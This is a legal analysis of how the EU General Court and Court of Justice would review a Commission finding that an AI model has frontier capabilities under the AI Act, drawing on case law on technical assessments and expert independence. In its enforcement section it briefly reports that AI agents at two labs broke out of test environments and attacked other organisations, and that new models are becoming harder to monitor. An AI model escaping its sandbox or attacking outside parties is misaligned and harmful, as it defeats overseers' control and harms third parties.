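# How EU courts would review a European Commission finding that an AI model has frontier capabilities

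## What the Commission decides about a model and how that decision reaches the Court

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on AI. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Every provider of such a model must meet documentation and transparency requirements. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models, termed "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

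The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, as the European Parliament and Council noted in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. A provider that disagrees with the Commission about whether its model is among the most capable must therefore go to the EU courts in Luxembourg, first to the General Court and then, on points of law, to the Court of Justice. Neither court appears to have ruled on such a dispute by early December 2026, so the best guide to what they would do is their case law on other technical, scientific and economic findings. How that case law would apply depends on what the Commission decides about a model and which of its decisions can be challenged in court.

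### The legal test

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", and Recital 111 repeats this definition. A model is judged against the best models of the day, so the threshold rises whenever a laboratory releases a better one.

The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or who must have recorded their capabilities. It also leaves unclear whether a model qualifies if it equals the leaders at programming but trails them at everything else. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The comparison is therefore probably only with models on the market, so a stronger system that a laboratory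 has not released would not raise the threshold.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms make with it.

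The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text in force since 27 July 2026, uses these definitions to set out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. Under point (a), a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, as assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), it belongs if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. In this report, a frontier-capability finding means a Commission finding that a model has high-impact capabilities or equivalent ones. A designation is a Commission decision that puts a particular model in the class.

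Because benchmarks are contestable, the legislators added a numerical threshold. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The count is cumulative. According to Recital 111, it includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and any other pre-deployment activity meant to make the model more capable. According to the same recital, compute was only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the Act entered into force, and the threshold will change as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can add benchmarks the same way. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

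A model above the threshold is presumed to be in the class unless its provider can show otherwise. A model below it is not presumed to be outside the class, because point (a) applies to any model that in fact has the capabilities. This includes a small, efficiently trained model that performs like the leading models, and its provider is expected to recognise that.

For designations under point (b), the Commission must take account of the seven criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Three describe how the provider made the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute, which the Commission may infer from estimates of cost, time or energy. The fourth is the kinds of input and output the model handles. The fifth, which is closest to capability as engineers understand it, covers benchmarks and evaluations, including the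 number of tasks the model can do without further training, its adaptability to new tasks, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The last two concern reach: impact on the internal market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and the number of registered end-users.

The Annex does not assign weights to its criteria or set a pass mark. Recital 111 describes the process as an "overall assessment", and the courts usually allow an authority some discretion in such assessments. A designation could also rest mainly on reach, in which case the dispute would be about counting business users and would barely involve capability.

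Article 51(1)(b) and recital 111 set different standards, which a provider's lawyers would probably notice. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission must find that a model's capabilities are equivalent to those in point (a), meaning those of the most advanced models. Recital 111 instead describes equivalence to what "the set threshold" captures, meaning a model at 10^25 operations. A model just above that figure may be much less capable than the best models of 2026, so the recital's standard would let the Commission designate more models. The Court of Justice has long held that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. That favours requiring equivalence to the most advanced models, although the Commission could reply that the article and its presumption belong together and the recital only explains how they fit.

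The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed much of the Act but none of these provisions. They added Articles 75a to 75d, which let the AI Office carry out inspections and impose fines over certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. Those powers apply to products, and Articles 51 and 52 still govern the finding that a model is at the frontier.

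### Classification without a decision

Under point (a), a model enters the class by operation of law as soon as it meets the condition, without any action by the Commission, and the heavier duties follow. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure.

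An action for annulment is the standard way to challenge an EU measure, but a provider that believes its model falls outside point (a) has no Commission decision to challenge. Article 51 is legislation, and under *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (C-583/11 P, 2013) a company can seek annulment of a legislative act only if the act concerns it directly and individually. A general threshold almost never concerns a company individually. The two-month deadline for challenging Article 51 passed in 2024 in any case.

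In other fields, a company can often provoke a decision from a national authority, contest it in a national court and ask that court to refer a question to the Court of Justice. That route is limited here because no national authority decides anything about general-purpose models. The provider can notify the model and argue in the notification that it should not be in the class. Or it can stay silent and wait for the Commission to designate the model or fine the provider for failing to notify. Staying silent does lead to a decision the provider can challenge, but the provider will have broken the law if the model did belong in the class.

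A provider can challenge the threshold itself more easily if the Commission changes it. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a company challenge a regulatory act that concerns it directly and needs no implementing measures. A delegated act that lowered the threshold to, say, 5 × 10^24 would bring more models into the class without any further step, so a provider with a model between the old and new thresholds would have a good case for standing. If it missed the time limit for suing, it could still argue that the delegated act was unlawful when challenging a later decision about its own model.

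### The acts in which the finding can appear

The courts look at the substance of a measure and pay little attention to its name. In *IBM v Commission* (60/81, 1981), the Court of Justice held that a company can challenge a measure if it has binding legal effects that bring about a distinct change in the company's legal position. IBM's challenge to a statement of objections, which sets out the Commission's provisional case against a company, failed because the statement was only a step towards a decision. Recital 169 of the AI Act (reproduced on the page *Recital 169* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act) makes all Commission decisions under the Act subject to review by the EU Court "in accordance with the TFEU", which leaves the IBM test in place.

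A designation under Article 52(4) is the clearest case. The Commission adopts it on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, the group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The decision officially places the model in the class and gives the provider new duties, so the provider can almost certainly challenge it. A qualified alert is a preparatory step, so the provider would have to challenge its contents by challenging the decision that relied on it.

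Designation under Article 52(1) is similar but has a different trigger. The Commission may designate a model with systemic risks if it learns of one that the provider has not notified. The decision names the provider, so a challenge should be admissible. The Commission might object that the designation changed nothing because the model was already in the class by operation of law, but this argument is weak because the decision ends any doubt about the model's status and exposes the provider to enforcement on that basis. In practice, this kind of designation differs in content. It may rest on little more than the Commission's own estimate that training passed 10^25 operations, which a court can check more closely than an overall judgment about capability.

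The third act is the rejection of a provider's arguments. Under Article 52(2), a provider that notifies a model may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject arguments that fall short, and the model then counts as one with systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines have the provider base these arguments on the model's capabilities. How far such arguments can go is disputed.

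The better view is that a rejection is a challengeable act, although the Commission could argue that it leaves the provider's position unchanged because the notified model was already in the class. The Act offers the provider a way out of the class, and the rejection closes it. The courts treat a refusal as challengeable when the applicant could have challenged the act it requested, and a decision to release a model from the class would plainly have legal effects. For most providers near the frontier, the rejection will be the natural decision to challenge, because their models are likely to pass the compute threshold that obliges them to notify.

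A provider would probably gain less from overturning a rejection than from overturning a designation. If the General Court annuls a designation under Article 52(4), the ground for classifying the model disappears, but if it annuls a rejection, the Commission must reconsider the provider's arguments, and point (a), with its presumption, still applies in the meantime. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties while it waits. A provider that receives no answer could formally call on the Commission to decide and then bring an action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU.

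Under Article 52(5), a provider may ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Reassessment is important under a relative test because a model that matched the leaders one year may be well behind them the next. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, that is a new decision, which the provider can challenge. It is less certain whether the provider can challenge a refusal to reassess. The courts do not treat a reply that merely confirms an earlier decision as a new act, so a party cannot restart an expired time limit by asking the same question again. A provider with new and substantial facts should still be able to bring a challenge, but the case may then be only about whether the Commission had to reassess the designation.

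The right to ask for reassessment covers only designations under paragraph 4. The text gives no such right to a provider whose model the Commission designated under paragraph 1 or whose arguments it rejected under paragraph 3. The first court case matters more for those providers because it may be their only one.

Of the six acts, publication on the Commission's list under Article 52(6) is the least clearly open to challenge. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Where the Commission has already designated a model or rejected a provider's arguments, the entry only records that decision. It is harder to say whether a provider can challenge an entry made without an earlier decision, because the Commission takes the model to be in the class under point (a). The closest comparison, *Bilbaína de Alquitranes v ECHA*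 (T-93/10, 2013), only partly helps the provider. The General Court agreed to hear a challenge to the European Chemicals Agency's identification of a coal-tar pitch as a substance of very high concern, because the identification itself gave suppliers new duties to inform their customers. Entry on the AI Act list adds no duties beyond those that already apply under point (a). A provider would have to argue that the Commission first took a firm position on its model by listing it, and that the entry was therefore in substance a decision. That argument is reasonable but could fail, so a careful provider would ask for a formal decision as well as challenging the entry in court.

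Finally, the Commission may fine a provider under *Article 101* of the AI Act for intentional or negligent infringements, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. These infringements include refusing the Commission access to a model for an evaluation and supplying incorrect information. Article 55 applies only to models in the systemic-risk class, so a decision fining a provider for breaching it must contain a frontier-capability finding or rely on an earlier one. The provider can certainly challenge the fine, and it can also dispute the classification if the Commission makes the finding for the first time in that decision. If the provider missed the time limit for challenging an earlier designation, the courts will very probably treat that designation as final.

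Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The provider cannot challenge those findings separately in court, just as IBM could not challenge its statement of objections. Article 52 does not expressly give providers a right to be heard before a designation, but they have that right under Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers any individual measure that would affect a person adversely.

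### The action for annulment

Under Article 263 TFEU, a provider can challenge a designation addressed to it without showing anything more about its standing. A business customer, a competitor or a campaign group will struggle to sue, because it would have to prove that the decision concerns it directly and individually. Since *Plaumann* (25/62, 1963), the Court of Justice has required proof that the decision singles the applicant out much as it does the addressee. Member states, the Council and the European Parliament need no special standing, but unless one of them sues, a Commission decision to accept a provider's arguments and release its model from designation may in practice go unchallenged.

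The strict time limit is two months from notification of the decision, or from publication if the Commission publishes it instead, plus a flat ten days that the courts' rules add for distance. This is short for a dispute about benchmark results, because a provider that wants independent experts to repeat an evaluation has about ten weeks to get a usable report into the application.

The Court can annul the decision on four grounds: lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the Treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application, and misuse of powers. Nearly everything a provider would want to argue falls under the second and third. Failure to give adequate reasons or to hear the provider is a procedural breach. A misreading of Article 3(64), a wrong figure for training compute and an untenable judgment about capability count as breaches of the Act,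 which fall under the third ground.

Bringing the action does not suspend the decision, so the provider must comply with Article 55 unless the President of the General Court grants interim measures. To obtain them, the provider must show an arguable case and a threat of serious and irreparable harm before judgment. Compliance costs alone rarely meet that standard, because financial loss can usually be compensated later. If the provider wins, the General Court declares the decision void and the Commission must take the measures needed to comply with the judgment. It may still adopt a new decision that reaches the same result with better support.

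The General Court hears the case first and is the only court that examines the facts. Its judges are generalists in EU law. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice within two months, on points of law only. That court will not weigh the benchmark evidence again unless the General Court distorted it, meaning that the General Court read into a document something that is plainly not there.

Several EU regulators have an extra layer of review that the AI Act lacks. A company that disputes certain decisions of the European Chemicals Agency goes first to the agency's board of appeal, which has technically qualified members as well as lawyers. In *BASF Grillo-Werke v ECHA* (T-125/17, 2019) the General Court held that this board, because of its expertise, can examine whether a scientific assessment was wrong and is not limited to looking for manifest errors. The AI Office is part of the Commission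 and has no such board, so the first independent body to review a frontier-capability finding will be a court that does not claim expertise in machine learning. On complex points, that court applies a lighter standard of review than the chemicals board does.

### How closely the judges look

EU judges apply different levels of scrutiny to different parts of the same decision. They decide questions of law for themselves. If the Commission reads "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" to mean the twenty best models on the market and the General Court thinks it means the best three or four, the Court applies its own reading, even if the Commission's is reasonable.

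The judges also fully review the facts, checking on the evidence before them whether the Commission got them right. These are matters with a correct answer, such as how many operations a training run used, what score a model obtained on a given test and how many registered business users had access on a given date.

The third level of review applies to complex technical, scientific or economic assessments. The courts leave the Commission a margin of discretion in these, so they do not substitute their own view and will annul only for a manifest error of assessment. Deciding whether a model's scores, taken together, mean that it "matches" the leaders is probably an assessment of this kind, and the overall assessment under Annex XIII almost certainly is.

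*AIUFFASS and AKT v Commission* (T-380/94, 1996) contains a leading statement of what a challenger must prove. Two textile industry associations contested the Commission's approval of British state aid for a new textile plant in Northern Ireland, partly by attacking its economic assessment of the market. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held that challengers can establish a manifest error only if their evidence is enough to make the decision's factual assessments implausible. The General Court also applied this test outside state aid, to scientific assessments, in *Dow AgroSciences v Commission* (T-475/07, 2011), a case about the herbicide trifluralin.

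The AIUFFASS test is demanding because the provider must show that the Commission's conclusion is implausible. Suppose the Commission relies on five benchmarks that put a model level with the leading models, and the provider produces three others that put it a year behind. This shows that experts could disagree, but it is not enough, because a sensible assessor could still reach the Commission's conclusion. The provider would do better to show that the five benchmarks cannot support the conclusion at all, for instance because the test questions had leaked into the training data and the scores measured memorisation.

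Much of a real case would be about which level of review applies to each issue, since a provider gains from every issue it can move out of the third category. The boundaries can be hard to draw, as training compute shows. Whether the operations spent on generating synthetic data count towards 10^25 is a question of law, while the number of operations in the provider's logs is a fact. If the provider has kept no usable logs and the Commission estimates the number from energy use and the number of chips, the estimate begins to look like a complex technical assessment, and the Commission would ask for its margin of discretion. The provider would argue that the estimate is still a finding of fact, however difficult the calculation.

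Even within its margin of discretion, the Commission has a duty of care to examine carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the case. It must also give reasons that allow the provider to understand the decision and the judges to review it. Challengers who cannot prove that an assessment was implausible sometimes win by proving that the authority left something out.

For fines, however, Article 101(5) of the Act gives the EU Court unlimited jurisdiction, so the judges may cancel, reduce or increase the sum based on their own view of what the infringement deserves, without first finding an error. The Court of Justice held in *Galp Energía España v Commission* (C-603/13 P, 2016), a competition case, that this jurisdiction extends only to the amount of the fine and does not let the judges alter the infringement the Commission found. A frontier-capability finding inside a fining decision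 would therefore get the same layered review as one in a designation. The provider would also run a small risk, absent from a designation case, that the judges increase the fine.

### Where enforcement stands

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, as Soares explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed the date.

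The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, described them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, so the AI Office was already distinguishing them from other providers, apparently based on notifications and the compute presumption. Mätzler also reported that the Office had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, which should eventually give the Office its own evidence of models' capabilities.

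The Commission may need that evidence. It does not appear to have published any designation decision, or the list that Article 52(6) requires, by early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that three advocacy groups wrote to EU leaders in November. The groups complained that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including those about compute use and evaluation results. A contested classification would depend on those two kinds of evidence.

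In the autumn the Commission focused instead on incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, AI agents at the two companies had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Euronews, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), described this as an investigation, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, noted that lawyers disputed whether the Act extended that far. The Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

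On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc described a legal dispute over whether the Act's research exemption covers the incidents, which happened during testing, and whether they could still amount to a failure of risk assessment. The dispute is mostly a question of law, on which the Court would not defer to the Commission. It also affects classification, because a model used only for a company's internal research may fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, in which case it cannot be in the systemic-risk class, however capable it is.

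## The electron microscope and sodium oxybate cases: the experts behind a technical finding

The Commission's margin of discretion on technical questions is subject to conditions on who does the technical work and how. The leading case on them arose from a German customs bill of just under 35,000 marks. Between 1979 and 1981, the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese scanning electron microscope, the JSM-35C, for its chemistry, biology and geology departments. European law exempted scientific instruments from customs duty unless a manufacturer in the Community (now the EU) made one "of equivalent scientific value". The Munich customs office first let the microscope in duty-free, then demanded payment in 1982. When the university objected, the office asked the Commission to decide.

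In July 1983 the Commission found that a Philips instrument made in the Netherlands, the PSEM 500 X, was equivalent, so the university had to pay. The university sued, and Germany's Federal Finance Court asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid. In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), case C-269/90, the Court of Justice held that the decision was invalid.

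### Deference before 1991

The German court had doubts about the Court of Justice's earlier case law. In *Universität Hamburg* (216/82, 1983), the judges had said that they could fault the content of a customs decision that followed the responsible committee's advice only for a manifest error of fact or law or a misuse of power. An Advocate General, a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges rule, applied that test in *Control Data* (13/84; *Opinion of Advocate General*, 1986). The Advocate General thought the Court should examine the technical detail only as far as necessary to find such an error.

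The committee's advice did not necessarily contain much science. In 1984 the Court heard another case comparing a Japanese microscope with a Philips one, this time involving the University of Groningen. According to the Court of Justice's *Opinion of Mr Advocate General* (1984) in that case, the people at the committee's meeting came from the ministries responsible for customs in nine member states, and the Commission conceded that they were not scientific or technical experts. They met to exchange information and did not try to assess equivalence scientifically. A scientist from the Commission's research centre at Ispra gave an oral opinion, but the report of the meeting omitted it.

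Philips had also written reports on the merits of its own product, which the Groningen institute obtained only after the Commission had made its decision. The Commission told the Court of Justice in *University of Groningen v Inspecteur der Invoerrechten en Accijnzen, Groningen* (1984) that the Dutch authorities had also used Philips's laboratory when they examined the application. The Advocate General proposed that the Court declare the decision void because the institute had been given no chance to answer this material, but he would not treat the lack of scientific evaluation as a manifest error by itself.

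Even under the deferential test, applicants could make some technical arguments. *Control Data* concerned two American computers that worked in units of 60 bits, which made them unusually fast at very large and precise calculations. The Commission had dismissed this feature as not specific to these machines, but accepted at the hearing that it had misunderstood the point. The Advocate General considered the mistake material, because the Court could not be sure that the Commission would otherwise have reached the same result. An applicant could therefore challenge a finding by showing that the Commission had misunderstood the machine, but had very little basis for arguing that the wrong people had examined it.

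### What the Court required in Munich

In 1991 the Court of Justice remained deferential, accepting that the Commission needs a power of appraisal in procedures that involve complex technical evaluations. But it held that where an institution has such a power, the procedural rights of the people affected are "of even more fundamental importance". Those rights include the duty of care, the right to be heard and the right to adequate reasons.

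The Court explained that judges can verify whether the facts and law on which the discretion depends were present only if these three requirements are met. Judges who will not redo a scientific comparison need another reason to trust it, and they can check the quality of the process. The Commission had failed to meet all three.

On the duty of care, the Commission admitted that it had always followed the expert group's opinion because it had no other source of information about the instruments. The group therefore had to include people who knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, or take advice from people who did. The Court found no evidence of that knowledge in the minutes of the meeting or in what the Commission said at the hearing. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 July 1983* (1983) records that the group consisted of representatives of the member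 states.

The university also had no chance to explain its position to the experts or to comment on their information and recommendation. The customs regulation gave it no right to do so, but the Court recognised one anyway. It reasoned that the importing institution knows best what its instrument must be able to do, so the comparison had to start from the university's own account of its research.

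The decision's reasons were inadequate because they repeated the wording of an earlier decision and did not explain scientifically why the Philips microscope was equivalent. The Commission had been using standard wording for some time. *Commission Decision of 30 December 1982* refused the exemption for another JSM-35C, wanted for research on how structural components behave in fire. It found that equivalent apparatus existed "on the basis of information received from Member States" and named the same Philips instrument along with two British ones. The Munich university wanted to study electrochemical processes, plastics and biological systems, sometimes at −150 °C. Adequate reasons would presumably have addressed whether the Philips instrument could do that.

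The duty of care has since spread well beyond customs law. In *Between Discretion and Proportionality*, Hofmann says it appears throughout the EU courts' case law and is central to how closely they review a decision, but he questions whether it achieves everything the courts ask of it. There is reason for that doubt, because a court that reviews the process can strike down a scientifically correct conclusion or uphold a wrong one if the file is in good order.

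### From equivalent microscopes to equivalent models

A frontier-capability finding is the same kind of judgment. The Commission compares one model with others, concludes that it is on a par with them, and imposes a burden on that basis. Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act even uses the word "equivalent". Both comparisons are technical, and the party that bears the burden knows more about its own microscope or model than the Commission does.

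The comparison is harder for AI models. The Munich microscope had a defined set of research uses, and the Philips instrument was a fixed product with a specification. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the Commission must choose which tasks count. The leading models change every few months, and a model's score on a test depends on the prompts, tools and computing time the evaluator gives it. The Commission would use these difficulties to argue for a wide margin of discretion. Under the Munich principle, judges review procedure more strictly when that margin is wide.

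A provider could look for the same defects that the university found. If the Commission used tests of virology, software security and mathematics to conclude that a model matches the leading models, expertise in machine learning alone might not be enough, because the Court asked for knowledge of the fields in which people would use the microscope. The Commission would need a record of who assessed the virology answers and what qualified them.

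The provider should also see the results while it can still influence them. It may know, for example, that a high score came from a search tool that the evaluators supplied and that the model does much worse without it. The courts usually annul a decision for failure to hear the provider only if the provider might otherwise have defended itself better, and a point like this would probably meet that condition. The Commission's reasons are most at risk of being found inadequate if it designates several models at once from a template and changes only the names and scores.

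The Commission has two replies that it did not have in 1991. First, the AI Office now has its own technical staff, including a lead scientific adviser for model testing, so the Commission need not depend on one group of outside experts. If its own staff repeated the comparison competently, a weakness in the outside group might matter less. Second, the customs rules were unusually favourable to the importer, because the authorities could refuse the exemption only if they had established for certain that an equivalent instrument existed. The AI Act has no such rule, and for a model above the compute threshold the presumption favours the Commission.

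### The experts on Hopveus

Competent experts can still have interests in the outcome. *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (Court of Justice, 2024, C-291/22 P) concerned Hopveus, a medicine containing sodium oxybate that the French company D & A Pharma had developed to treat alcohol dependence. In 2018 the company applied to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for a conditional marketing authorisation. The agency's committee for human medicines gave an unfavourable opinion in October 2019, and the company asked it to re-examine the application. The committee consulted a group of experts formed for the purpose and again gave an unfavourable opinion. The Commission refused the authorisation in July 2020.

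Two of the experts had links to other drug companies. Expert B was the principal investigator in the European Phase III trial of AD 04, another treatment for alcohol dependence, which Adial Pharmaceuticals had developed. Expert A was a consultant to Lundbeck and Janssen on individual medicines. The General Court saw no problem with these links because the group had reached its conclusions collectively, neither expert had led it, and D & A Pharma could not point to any biased statement. It also read the agency's policy on competing interests as permitting both experts to take part.

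The Court of Justice disagreed on every point. Impartiality has a subjective side, which concerns whether a person is in fact biased, and an objective side, which concerns appearances and safeguards. To satisfy objective impartiality, an EU body must offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt as to any bias". An applicant does not have to prove that an expert said or did anything improper, which would be very hard because such groups deliberate in confidence. An expert's conflict of interest still matters when the group gives a collective opinion, because any member may influence the discussion and the group's opinion may decide the case.

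The General Court had also found that the two medicines did not compete, because AD 04 was for patients who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for those who wanted to stop. The Court of Justice considered this too narrow. A doctor might move the same patient from one medicine to the other as symptoms changed, so the General Court should have made an overall assessment of whether the two were potential competitors. If they were, the company behind AD 04 had a considerable commercial interest in the refusal of Hopveus, and Expert B could not even take part in the discussions.

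These errors were enough to overturn the General Court's judgment, but the Court of Justice annulled the refusal of Hopveus on another ground. The agency's published guidelines said that the committee would "systematically" consult the standing scientific advisory group for the relevant field if an applicant asked in time and gave reasons. D & A Pharma had asked for the psychiatry group. The committee formed an ad hoc group instead because it thought one would be better suited to its questions, and it never examined whether alcohol dependence fell mainly within psychiatry. The agency had limited its own discretion by publishing the guidelines, and it breached an essential procedural requirement by not following them.

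The Court of Justice's press release, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), states that a member of the group had a conflict of interest. The judgment does not go as far, because the Court never made its own overall assessment of whether the two medicines were rivals. The Court's statement of the test is still authoritative, and a provider could rely on it to challenge any Commission finding that draws on outside experts.

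### Independence under the AI Act

Outside experts can contribute to a frontier-capability finding in two ways. The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model, or the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. Article 68(2) of the EU AI Act requires panel members to have expertise in AI, to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Article 92 applies the same criteria to appointed evaluators, who may come from the panel.

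That article allows evaluations to check compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, and to investigate the systemic risks of models already in the systemic-risk class. Neither purpose expressly covers testing a model to decide whether it belongs in the class. The Commission would probably describe such a test as a check on whether the provider had complied with its duty to notify. Whether the article would then permit the test is a question of law.

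Under Article 3 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the Commission must consider certain links when it assesses an appointed evaluator's independence. These include any shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, and any earlier appointment to carry out evaluations for the Commission. The Commission must also consider any contracts the evaluator had with the model's provider or another provider in at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Each evaluator must make a declaration of interest and remain independent throughout the appointment.

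None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. Under the regulation alone, the Commission could appoint an evaluator who has a current contract with the provider's main competitor. *D & A Pharma* suggests that this would be risky. The Commission could reply that a designation, unlike the refusal of a medicine, leaves the product on the market, and that the competitor gains little because it probably has the same duties already. That is a fair distinction, but the heavier duties could still be expensive and time-consuming for a small provider, and the provider needs to show only a legitimate doubt about the evaluator's impartiality.

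Past links are harder to judge, because the interests in *D & A Pharma* were current. The Commission must examine at least the previous 12 months and may look further back, but a contract that ended 18 months earlier falls outside the mandatory period. Someone who left a laboratory three years ago and still owns its shares might have no recent contract with it, yet would have a larger financial stake than an evaluator who did one small job for it in the past year. If the Commission checked only the 12 months, it would struggle to show that it had offered sufficient guarantees.

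A provider may submit reasoned observations about an evaluator under Article 3(5). If it objects that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria, Article 3(6) provides for ending the appointment only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" this. That standard is much higher than the legitimate doubt that is enough under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above an implementing regulation. The Commission could defend the clause as a rule for removing evaluators midway, after it has already checked their independence. Even so, it could not answer a Charter argument in court merely by showing that the provider had not produced such proof.

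The provider should object as soon as it learns who the evaluator is. If it later contests the Commission's decision in court, it should also challenge Article 3 itself, as Article 277 TFEU allows. D & A Pharma did not challenge the medicines agency's policy in this way, so the Court ruled only on how the agency had to interpret and apply it.

Article 4 of the regulation lets the Commission appoint panel members directly, without a call for applications, so a member who supported a qualified alert about a model could then evaluate that model. In *August Wolff and Remedia v Commission* (C-680/16 P, 2019), the Court of Justice held that an overlap of functions can compromise objective impartiality regardless of the person's conduct. A provider could argue that someone who has already warned the AI Office about a model is not a neutral judge of it. The Commission can easily avoid this problem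 by appointing someone else.

### The shortage of evaluators

The practical objection to strict independence rules is that few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and many of them have worked with the laboratories. This is partly because thorough testing often requires more access than the public version offers, and the developer decides who gets it. More experienced evaluators therefore tend to be less independent.

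The AI Office faced the same tension when it considered the outside evaluators that providers use to meet their duties under Article 55. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the Office invited organisations with demonstrated experience of high-quality evaluations to a workshop in July 2026, and that 19 took part. The Office proposed to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The scoring system does not cover evaluators the Commission itself appoints, and the Office described its views as subject to change, so they probably do not bind it as the medicines agency's guidelines bound that agency. But the Commission would find it awkward to defend a lower standard for its own evaluators.

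If the Commission barred everyone with a past link to an AI laboratory, it might be left with able academics who had never tested a frontier model. The provider could then challenge the finding under *Technische Universität München*, arguing that the experts lacked the necessary technical competence. This would also harm the public interest, since inexperienced evaluators may miss dangerous capabilities or credit a model with abilities it does not have.

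In *D & A Pharma*, the Court of Justice accepted that the need for the best possible scientific advice can justify some relaxation of objective impartiality, and that the medicines agency has broad discretion in setting its criteria. But the restrictions on experts must be proportionate to the interests at stake, and an agency cannot adopt inadequate ones "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available". A shortage of experts can therefore help justify appointing someone whose work for a laboratory was minor or ended some time ago, but it is unlikely to justify appointing someone whom a direct competitor is paying at the time.

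The Commission can also use experts with conflicts of interest without letting them judge the model. It could ask them for written evidence on how to run a test, disclose their interests, let the provider respond, and leave the assessment to independent evaluators and its own staff. That would take longer, but it would supply the knowledge the Munich group lacked and keep people with a commercial interest out of the deliberations. The Commission could also disagree with its experts if it explained why, a point developed in the *Pfizer* judgment.

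A provider that wins on these grounds may only delay the finding, because the Commission can repeat the procedure properly and the EU courts cannot order it to appoint particular experts. In March 1983 the Court annulled the Commission's first decision on the *Control Data* computers because it could not tell whether the Commission had applied clear criteria. Nearly seven months later the Commission refused the exemption again, with fuller reasons, and the Advocate General considered the delay reasonable. A leading AI model can fall well behind its competitors in that time. That would help the provider if the Commission had to compare the model with the leaders at the date of the new decision, but the AI Act does not specify which date counts.

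## Tetra Laval, CK Telecoms and Intel: how closely the courts check economic assessments

A provider that wants to change the result, and not only the procedure, has to challenge the Commission's assessment. The most developed case law on such challenges is in competition law. There, the Commission predicts how a merger will affect a market, or calculates whether a dominant firm's discounts could shut out a rival, and economists often disagree about the answers. The courts leave the Commission a margin of discretion on these questions, but over the decades they have come to examine the evidence much more closely.

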